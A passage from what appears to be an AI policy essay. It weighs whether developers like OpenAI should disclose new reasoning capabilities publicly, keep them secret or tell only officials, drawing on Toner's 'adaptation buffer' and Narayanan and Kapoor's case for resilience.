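The earlier cases support part of this argument. A shortage of computing power was the biggest obstacle for organisations trying to match GPT-3, and small groups could not have trained R1-Zero. But a shortage of chips affects who reaches a capability first more than who eventually has it. Meta replicated GPT-3 at a fraction of OpenAI's cost by starting later. A country with fewer chips can concentrate them on one method once someone else has shown that it works.

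Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), proposed that governments and companies use this delay to strengthen their defences against misuse. She called the time between the first demonstration of a capability and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer", when the capability is still expensive and only a few developers have it.

Defenders had little time before models comparable to o1 became widely available. DeepSeek published R1's weights on the day it released the model, so wide availability came as soon as the first comparable rivals did. If DeepSeek had offered R1 only through an interface, defenders would have had longer.

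If OpenAI had kept o1 secret, reasoning models would have spread later, but the public could have had less warning. By the estimate that o1's example saved rivals about six months, an open rival might have appeared after ten months instead of four.

| OpenAI's choice | Months until an open rival appears | Months of warning for the public | Months of warning for officials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announce publicly | 4 | 4 | 4 |
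| Tell nobody | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Tell only officials and selected defenders | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The third choice looks best for officials, but only if nobody leaks the news and they can prepare without explaining why. They might quietly test government systems against a new kind of attack, but they could hardly persuade thousands of companies to replace their encryption without giving a reason. The cryptography warning therefore had to be at least partly public.

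Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, also prefer preparation to secrecy. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argued that attempts to keep capabilities from spreading are hard to enforce, because the knowledge is widespread and costs keep falling. They added that such attempts concentrate power in a few companies and leave society exposed if a single control fails. They recommended resilience, which means limiting the damage attacks can do, whoever has the technology. For instance, an email filter can block a fraudulent message whether a person or any company's model wrote it.

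Resilience works less well when defenders need more time than the buffer allows. A software company can sometimes fix a flaw in days, but hospitals may take years to prepare for a new biological threat. Even a few extra months of secrecy could be valuable for dangers like that, if officials and defenders use the time to prepare. A general improvement in reasoning presents no single flaw to fix, and governments would probably gain more from early access to the evidence than from a developer's attempt to hide that the method works.
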